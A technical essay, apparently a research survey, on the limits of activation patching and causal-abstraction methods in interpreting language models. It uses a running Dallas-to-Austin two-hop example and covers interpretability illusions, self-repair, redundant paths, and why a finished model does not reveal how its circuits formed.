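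They found a case in GPT-2 small, involving the position signal that steers the name mover heads in the "John and Mary" sentences. An MLP between the heads that send this signal and the name movers has little known role in the task. Its output matrix maps 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction representing the position signal, both in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

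| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its unread part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average. For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the name mover heads. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers cannot read, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

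Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion". They argue that networks often spread information over directions that later layers only partly read, and that a good method should find such directions. They test their point on a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

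$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network's output equals its input, which the third unit carries. Makelov and colleagues treat this unit as the faithful direction and the diagonal of the first two units as the illusory one. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching along either direction gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of the third unit's direction that the output does not read, patching gives only 1.8. By this check, the faithful direction would also be an illusion.

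The output is 1.8 only if the shortened direction is left below unit length. A patch along that direction normally requires rescaling it to unit length, which brings the output back to 5. The diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions.

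In GPT-2 small, the two groups agree on the main measurements. The MLP patch changed the model's prediction only about 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any structure, and note that a large percentage change in the logit difference can leave the prediction unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if that patch alone can't change the prediction.

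This effect matters for claims about the bridge entity. In the two-coordinate example, "Sacramento" appears even though the model was not using that activation to represent the state. Replacing the whole activation has no effect, which reveals the problem. In the looped transformer, replacing the whole activation worked slightly better than replacing only the entity directions, so a dormant direction probably does not explain the result.

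### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally assumes that a variable is represented linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, so a researcher could also search for non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without any limit on the map from activations to variables, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network.

Their proof assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that every input produces a different activation in each layer, and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output. Each activation then roughly identifies its prompt. A flexible enough map can compute from that activation what the algorithm would answer, then construct an activation that makes the network give that answer. A model that had only memorised the pair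 "Dallas, Austin" could therefore appear to contain a variable for Texas.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the "John and Mary" task. Their algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, the accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

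The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, the maps succeeded on held-out examples, but one algorithm for a simpler task stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the limited size of their map.

The theorem does not apply when only linear maps are allowed, but linear maps could miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. The problem is smaller when the researcher does not fit a map to the desired answers. Swapping the whole activation between the Dallas and Oakland prompts requires no map. Massoli and colleagues fitted their linear probes to identify entities, not to make the patches succeed.

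### States the model never produces

A partial patch combines parts of two activations, and the combination may be one that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations for Californian cities lie within distance 1 of some centre, and two of them are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ relative to it. Replacing the second coordinate of the first activation with that of the second gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the natural range.

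Some of these changes are harmless. If the patched activation differs from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore, the rest of the computation stays the same. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a component that is normally silent. In another example from the same paper, relabelled here for the two states, a network has three units that respond only to positive inputs, and a total above 0 means California. A researcher tries to turn Texas activations into California ones by adding the average difference between them:

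| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural California activation | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural California activation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural Texas activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First Texas activation, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second Texas activation, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce "California", but the first works only through Unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. Its success is therefore little evidence of how the network normally recognises California. Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, another input changes the prediction to a third answer when it reaches 0.75 after the patch, instead of the usual 1.

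To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, the paper also fits the directions with a penalty on the distance between each patched activation and the average natural activation that should represent the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic test, the penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions fitted with less divergence also worked better in new settings. However, a silent component may still become active even when the distance is reduced, and the paper offers no general rule for recognising harmful cases.

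Swapping whole activations also reduces this problem, because the inserted vector comes from a real run. The vector may still be inconsistent with the activations at other positions. As a further check, Massoli and colleagues chose donors that differed as little as possible outside the entity directions. This changed the results by less than one percentage point, so unnatural mixtures probably do not explain why their patches succeeded.

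### Interpretable patterns with little effect

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied patterns that had looked like intermediate reasoning steps. They trained versions of GPT-2 small to use latent thoughts, internal states that the model feeds back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning. One training method, Coconut, gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts. Another, CODI, trains the model to compress written reasoning into them.

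Earlier work had found that Coconut seemed to represent several routes through a graph before narrowing to the correct one, and that CODI's latent thoughts decoded to intermediate results in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues compared both models with a control that followed Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding states back. The control showed the same narrowing on the graph task. On arithmetic, its decoded tokens matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. The patterns therefore don't depend on feeding states back.

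The researchers then removed the latent thoughts, or the corresponding tokens in the control, and measured accuracy:

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's apparent search through the graph made almost no difference to its answers. Similarly, when Aswal and colleagues patched the latent thoughts from one question into a run on another, they recovered almost none of the first question's output on the graph task. On arithmetic, however, patching all the thoughts together had a large effect in both Coconut and CODI.

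The effect on arithmetic does not confirm that the thoughts contain the decoded intermediate results, because removing a thought, or restoring all of them at once, tests only whether they influence the answer. Testing their content would require changing a particular intermediate result and predicting the new final answer.

### Controls for the Dallas experiment

Even if the swap between Dallas and Oakland works every time, it doesn't show which entity the patched state carries. The model would answer "Sacramento" whether the inserted part of the activation carried the city (Oakland), the state (California) or the answer (Sacramento). Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on single-hop facts, because an algorithm that just returns the donor's answer would make the same predictions.

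Inserting the same part of the Oakland activation into different prompts can separate these possibilities:

| Prompt receiving the patch | Normal answer | If the patch carries Oakland | If it carries California | If it carries Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| The motto of the state containing Dallas is | Friendship | Eureka | Eureka | Sacramento |
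| The capital of the country containing Dallas is | Washington | Washington | Sacramento | Sacramento |

The motto prompt distinguishes California from Sacramento, and the country prompt distinguishes it from Oakland. These predictions assume that the patch leaves the receiving prompt's own relations intact. If the patched state also carries the word "capital", for example, the model may answer the motto prompt with "Sacramento" for that reason.

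If the researcher fitted the directions with DAS, she should test them on cities and relations she didn't use to fit them. Donors that reach California without naming a city are especially useful, because directions that only encode cities should fail on them. She should also repeat the search on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the copy scores just as high, the score reflects the flexibility of the search rather than anything the model has learned.

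Patching random subspaces of the same dimension shows how often a patch of that size changes the answer by chance. Replacing the whole activation helps to detect dormant directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also recommends reporting how far the patched activations lie from natural ones and repeating the patch in varied contexts. For the Dallas experiment, varying the context could mean rewording the prompt or placing it after an unrelated paragraph, then checking whether the patch still gives "Sacramento".

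## Backup paths and shortcuts that patching can miss

If the swap between Dallas and Oakland passes all these controls, the researcher has good evidence that a state carrying "Texas" affects the answer. She still doesn't know whether the model has another path to "Austin", or which path contributes more when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step path and a shortcut side by side in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

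### When later components make up the loss

Suppose an attention head directly adds 4 to the logit for "Austin". The researcher replaces its output with one from an unrelated prompt, which adds nothing. She might expect the logit to fall by 4, but it falls by only 1, because later components now contribute 3 more than they did before. This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

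$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -1 - (-4) = 3$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. An ordinary patching experiment would report the drop of 1, a quarter of what the head contributes directly.

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an early example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. They then compared each later layer's contribution to the model's top-ranked token before and after the change.

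In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top-ranked token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits on average. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

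Only the attention layer's response suggests a second path to the answer. Suppose the head adds 4 to the logit for "Austin" and a later MLP responds by subtracting 3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1 and the formula again gives a self-repair of 3. But no other component has replaced the head's contribution, and the drop of 1 correctly measures how much the answer depends on the head.

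Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads and tested the models on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia-1B. Self-repair occurred in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing a head made the correct token more likely.

Part of the effect came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything else in the vector counts for more:

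$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

As an invented example, suppose the logit for "Austin" is 14 above the average logit, a head contributes 0.5 of this, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 14 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.23$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component works differently. By a rough measure, this mechanism offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

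Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in the last MLP layer that stop opposing a head's contribution once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most influential of the layer's 11,008 neurons often compensated for at least 10% of the lost contribution by itself. But the important neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested. A researcher who identifies the compensating neurons on one prompt therefore can't assume that the same ones matter on the next.

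Layers can also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exactly opposite ones. The strength of the correction also depended on how strong the previous layer's contribution was. In these models, removing a layer's output probably removes some of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. However, the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

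Incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for measuring how much each component contributes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if patching understates their effects. Components near the threshold may be wrongly included or left out, and on some narrow tasks the repair may be complete. Path patching from the head to the logits avoids part of the problem, and it recovers the direct effect of 4 when the normalisation factor is also fixed.

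### Causes that hide one another

Patching can also miss a component when another component does the same job at the same time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to patching's definition of a cause. Under this definition, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

He uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once and either alone would have broken it, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. By the definition, then, neither throw caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The either-input circuit described earlier has the same structure.

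The inputs can also take values between on and off. Suppose a neuron's output is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ starts at −4, and two heads that carry "Texas" each add 8. With both heads active, the output is almost exactly 1. Removing either head leaves $s = 4$ and an output of 0.98, so each head looks irrelevant. Removing both lowers the output to 0.02.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of it. A search that removes one component at a time can find the main head if the backup doesn't fully compensate, but it can find the backup only after removing the main head. Overdetermination, in which two components both act and either would be enough, is harder to detect because removing just one may have no visible effect.

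In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so patching can detect each one. The either-input circuits that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 may be exceptions.

Mueller also warns against assuming that the first step in a chain of effects must affect the last. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component at "Dallas" might affect a later head, and that head might affect the answer, even though changing the component leaves the answer the same.

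Searches that keep only components that affect the answer can therefore miss how the model builds its intermediate results. In Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit included a feature for continuing numbered lists, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the model's answer. The new circuit ran from detectors for individual numbers, through detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences.

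For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could likewise measure how each patch changes the strength of the model's internal representation of "Texas", as well as the logit for "Austin". She could then find components that compute "Texas" even if a shortcut keeps the final answer unchanged.

### Questions chosen to exclude shortcuts

"Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together in text about Texas, so a model can easily learn a direct association between them. This makes the Dallas prompt a poor test of whether models can chain facts without shortcuts.

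Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a more suitable set of questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. They excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text, and cases where the model could guess the answer. They measured how often a model answered a two-hop question correctly when it knew both single-hop facts. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

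The 80% is good evidence that some models can chain facts without a memorised shortcut. The difference between countries and years also means a result about one kind of bridge entity may not apply to another. The Dallas prompt uses a US state, and neither figure measures how well models would do on obscure towns in US states.

Pan and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts were filtered out. According to their summary, the model built a representation of the bridge entity when it chained the facts but not when it used a shortcut. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because questions that pass such a filter tend to concern less common facts and may be harder for other reasons.

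Filters based on which names appear together also can't remove every kind of shortcut. Pan and colleagues describe models that treated arithmetic operations as if their order didn't matter. These models did well on questions with a fixed format but failed when the premises came in a different order.

Some tasks let a model ignore earlier steps. In Liang and Pan's modulo-50 arithmetic task, if a step multiplies the previous result by 10, the next result depends only on the previous one's remainder after division by 5, so the model can discard the rest. For chains of four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number except zero preserves all the information about the previous result. When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus, the signs of step-by-step computation largely disappeared and accuracy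 fell.

### Answers readable before the bridge entity

Most of the evidence for the early-to-late path comes from two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* examines longer chains from MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with two to four hops and a known answer at each step. A four-hop version of the running example would be "Where was the mayor of the capital of the state containing Dallas born?", with Texas, Austin and the mayor as the bridge entities.

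The researchers tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B only on questions for which the model answered both the full question and every single-hop question correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3. They applied Patchscopes, the decoding method that Biran and colleagues had used, at the last token of the starting entity and at the last token of the question. For each entity in the chain, they recorded the first layer at which it appeared in the decoded text.

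If the model works through the chain one hop at a time, the first bridge entity should appear at the starting entity before the final answer appears at the last token. The table gives the average layers:

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting entity | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
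| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. The paper calls this layer-order inversion. GPT-J did not show this inversion on average, although only 42 of its four-hop questions qualified.

The averages for two-hop questions also show no inversion, which fits the early-to-late account, but many individual questions don't follow the usual order. When both the first bridge entity and the answer were readable in Llama 3, the answer appeared first in 37.2% of 258 two-hop questions, 46.0% of 185 three-hop questions and 69.8% of 116 four-hop questions.

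Some of these early readings may be noise. Text decoded from early layers can mention a common country or city by chance, and such names are often answers in the dataset. The researchers repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of decoded texts that were least similar to the questions. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the average gap between the answer and the first bridge entity fell from 1.37 layers to 0.17. When they removed 90% of the texts separately for each question, it fell only to 0.78. The inversion remained both times, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the filtering method.

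To explain the inversion, the paper proposes that models recall and then extract. In the early layers, MLPs recall many facts that might be relevant, using the entity at their own position and the context that attention has brought there. Some of these facts may belong to later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts what the answer needs. The paper writes the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over possible paths $\pi$:

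$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One path goes through the bridge entities in order, and another recalls the answer directly from the context, which the paper compares to intuition. On this account, the early-to-late order would be the most common pattern rather than a fixed procedure. The account fits the mixed results for individual questions, but it allows so many combinations of paths that it would fit almost any order of decoded entities.

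The researchers also used patching to find out whether the early states matter. They added noise to the starting entity, saved the resulting states, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. They measured each effect as the fall in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}}$$

In GPT-J, inserting corrupted states at the last few tokens in early layers had a larger effect than inserting them at the starting entity, and the effect increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, which had the clearest inversion, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the starting entity. This makes it doubtful that the answer decoded at layer 4 in Llama 3 is the main source of the model's final answer. Even the larger effect in GPT-J doesn't establish that the early states at the last tokens carried the answer, because the patches replaced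 whole states.

The order in which entities become readable doesn't establish the order of cause and effect. A later component may use "Texas" before Patchscopes can decode it, and the model may never use an answer that Patchscopes decodes early. Information that first appears at "Dallas" after layer 5 can't have influenced the hidden state at "is" after layer 4. But the model might form an early guess at "is" and later replace or strengthen it with an answer derived from "Texas". A researcher could test this by replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" after the early guess has appeared. If the model then answers "Sacramento", its answer still depends on the U.S. state represented there, even though "Austin" was readable first.

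### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even a complete search might not settle which explanation is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler operations:

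$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b)$$

$$(a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

Both formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate results, so looking inside the network might show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues ran every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign logical operations to each circuit's units that matched the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such explanations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

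They also worked in the other direction, looking for two candidate algorithms in the network's activations. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to groups of units with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and both algorithms had such matches. The tests therefore did not identify a single algorithm or a single location for it.

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, up to about four operations. Language models learn far more than four tasks, which might constrain their circuits more tightly, but they also have far more components.

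Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

Finding many circuits doesn't always mean that the explanations conflict. If one circuit for the Dallas prompt contains a chain through "Texas" and another contains a shortcut, the model may have both. The explanations conflict if they assign different intermediate results to the same units, or if each is presented as the only path. Running a circuit on its own, a test similar to faithfulness, can't rule out other paths because it doesn't show what the rest of the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for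 every part of the network and justify leaving components out.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants from an explanation. If she only wants to predict or change the model's answers, two explanations that work equally well may both be good enough. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. But to claim that the model reaches "Austin" by working out "Texas", she needs tests for which the competing explanations predict different results.

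### Tests that can reveal another path

To look for redundancy, a researcher can patch two suspected paths separately and then together. The table shows how far the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" might fall in three invented cases:

| Paths disrupted | Each path can replace the other | The paths add up | Only the chain matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through "Texas" | 1 | 5 | 8 |
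| Shortcut from "Dallas" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If she disrupted only one path at a time, she might conclude in the first case that neither mattered. Even with the combined result, she can't tell which path contributes more in a normal run. To find out, she could measure the direct effects of the components at the end of each path.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher adds one component at a time to the set she patches. She can also remove the components she has found and search again for backups. But each extra patch takes the model further from its normal state. If "Austin" disappears after she has removed ten heads, she may have damaged the model instead of removing its last path to the answer. Patching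 in outputs from the Oakland run instead would help her tell the difference, because the answer should then become "Sacramento".

Heimersheim and Nanda patch in both directions, which also helps to find paths that can replace each other. Mueller extends this idea to cases without a matched pair of prompts. A researcher can reduce a component's activity where it is normally high and increase it where it is normally low, then keep the component if either change affects the behaviour as expected.

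Mueller also recommends testing on held-out prompts that differ in controlled ways from those used in the search. For the Dallas question, a researcher could search for the path using large cities, then test it on small towns that rarely appear in text alongside their state capitals. If disrupting the state representation breaks the answers for towns but not for cities, the model may have a shortcut for the cities.

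## Why the path in a finished model does not reveal how it formed

Suppose these tests show that a model uses a shortcut for Dallas but chains two facts for a small Texan town. Several training histories could explain this result. An obvious explanation is that the training text mentions Austin much more often alongside Dallas than alongside the town. But the model might instead have learned both paths for every city and later lost one of them. The difference might also depend on the random starting point, and another one might have given the model the chain for Dallas as well. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to find out what different training would have produced.

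### Changing an activation and changing the training

McGrath and colleagues treat a network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables linked by equations. The prompt comes from outside, and the equations determine the activations and the output. The weights belong to the equations. A patch sets one variable and lets the later ones follow, so it estimates

$$M_\theta\big(x;\ do(h = h')\big)$$

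Here $M_\theta$ is the output of the model with weights $\theta$ on prompt $x$, and $do(h = h')$ means the researcher sets activation $h$ to the value $h'$. She can try any prompt, activation or value, but $\theta$ stays the same.

The formation of the path concerns where $\theta$ came from:

$$\theta = A(D, s, \lambda)$$

$A$ is the training algorithm and $D$ is the data. The seed $s$ determines the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and $\lambda$ stands for settings such as the learning rate. To claim that some part of the data produced the path, one has to compare

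$$m\big(A(D, s, \lambda)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad m\big(A(D', s, \lambda)\big)$$

where $D'$ is the data without that part and $m$ measures the path. For the Dallas prompt, $m$ could be how often swapping Texas for California changes the answer to "Sacramento". Claims about the seed or the settings need the same comparison with $s$ or $\lambda$ changed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, made such a comparison when they kept certain facts out of the second hop of all training questions and found that the model failed test questions that needed those facts there.

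Patching can therefore measure the result of a training experiment, but a single finished model supplies only one of the two values, and the other can't be worked out from that one. Two training histories may lead to the same $\theta$ and still respond differently to $D'$. Patching results depend on the history only through $\theta$, so they will be identical for both. The same is true of probes, weight analysis and any other method that uses only the finished model.

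### Two histories that end in the same network

A network with two weights is enough to show this:

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h = w_2 w_1 x$$

Suppose we train it on one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 6$, using gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - w_2 w_1)^2$, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(6 - w_2 w_1), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(6 - w_2 w_1)$$

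It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_2^2 - w_1^2\right) = 2w_2\frac{dw_2}{dt} - 2w_1\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 0$$

because both terms equal $2w_1 w_2(6 - w_2 w_1)$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this result for linear networks. They also showed that the product of the weights moves steadily towards its target, which here is 6.

Training takes $(w_1, w_2)$ to $(2, 3)$ from either $(0, \sqrt 5)$ or $(\sqrt{11}, 4)$. The difference $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ is 5 at both starting points, since $5 - 0 = 5$ and $16 - 11 = 5$. Training keeps this difference at 5 and brings the product $w_1 w_2$ to 6, and $(2, 3)$ is the only pair of positive weights that satisfies both conditions.

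| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | $(0, \sqrt 5)$ | $(\sqrt{11}, 4)$ |
| Output for $x = 1$ before training | 0 | 13.3 |
| Final weights | $(2, 3)$ | $(2, 3)$ |
| Output for $x = 1$ after training | 6 | 6 |
| Output after patching in $h = 4$ from a run on $x = 2$ | 12 | 12 |
| Change in output due to the training example | +6 | −7.3 |

In the first run, the input had no effect on the output at first, and training built the path between them. In the second, the path started more than twice as strong as it needed to be, and training weakened it. Since the final weights are identical, every patch gives the same result in both networks. Yet without the training example, the first network would still output 0 and the second 13.3.

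These runs differ only in their starting points, but runs on different data can also end at the same weights. For example, training from $(0, \sqrt 5)$ on $x = 2$ and $y = 12$ would end at $(2, 3)$.

Patching a language model yields a limited set of results, which many different sets of weights could produce. These results are therefore compatible with more training histories than the full weights, which two runs would hardly ever share. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on text with different rules for placing a marker of subject–verb agreement. Using interchange interventions, they found the same modular solution in all the models. The model with the most natural rule reached nearly 100% on this test earlier than the others, after about 1,500 training steps, but a comparison of the finished models would not have shown that.

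A path may also have looked different earlier in training. *CausalGym* (2024) applied interventions to checkpoints of Pythia-1B on two grammatical tasks. At first, the model moved information directly from the relevant word to the output position. Later it added intermediate steps in the middle layers, and in one task the main verb became part of the mechanism only after step 10,000. If the two-hop path developed the same way, the model would have had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" before one through "Texas". Someone who saw only the finished path might assume that the route through "Texas" formed first, because "Texas" comes before "Austin" in the computation.

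The effect of a state can reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) patched the position of the repeated name in sentences like the "John and Mary" example. When performance was at its lowest, disrupting the state at the second "John" strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. After training, the same disruption weakened that preference. The other positions tested also had large effects, but none changed sign. Patching only the finished model would have missed the state's earlier harmful effect.

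### The case for studying development

In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, Saphra (2023) criticises methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares them with the old European belief that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was being a good Christian host. After Darwin considered how such behaviour evolves, it seemed more likely that the cuckoo had tricked the bird.

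Saphra suggests several reasons why a trained model might contain a feature that looks meaningful. The feature may have been useful early in training and since lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may have been a precondition for something else, or it may be a side effect that never had a function. Features can also compete, so one weakens as another develops.

Some of these possibilities are less of a problem for patching than for probes, since a well-designed patch on an unused feature should have little effect. Saphra accepts that interventions help, but points out that they test only certain behaviours and may push the model into states it doesn't handle normally. Even a perfect patch would show only that the feature has no function now, not whether it ever had one.

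She gives an example from her own research. Her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins, or low-lying regions, of the loss surface. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other, and the finished models were compatible with both explanations. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

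Saphra proposes repeating an analysis at several checkpoints during training, which takes little extra work when the checkpoints already exist. She accepts that researchers can establish simple facts from a static model, such as which neurons respond to a given property, but says that causal claims about training may need experiments as well as observation.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most mechanistic interpretability "remains fundamentally descriptive" because it explains what a model computes but not why the computation developed. Saphra is a co-author, so the two pieces are not independent. The word "descriptive" understates patching, which establishes causes within a run of the model. But it is fair as a comment on formation, because patching experiments take the weights as given.

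Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single output class. These neurons had seemed a promising way to interpret networks, but later work found that they harmed performance. A study of training then explained them as leftovers from an early stage. Biderman and colleagues also note that researchers often study a circuit in a single model, without checking whether it appears at other sizes, with other seeds or at other points in training. They cite work that did check and found that high-level mechanisms stayed fairly consistent while the particular neurons involved changed considerably.

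### What a recipe tends to produce and what one run owes to its data

The question "Why did the model learn this path?" can be about why a training recipe (the algorithm, data and settings) tends to produce the path across seeds, or about how the data shaped this particular model, given its seed and data order. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse these two questions when studying data attribution, which links a model's behaviour to its training examples.

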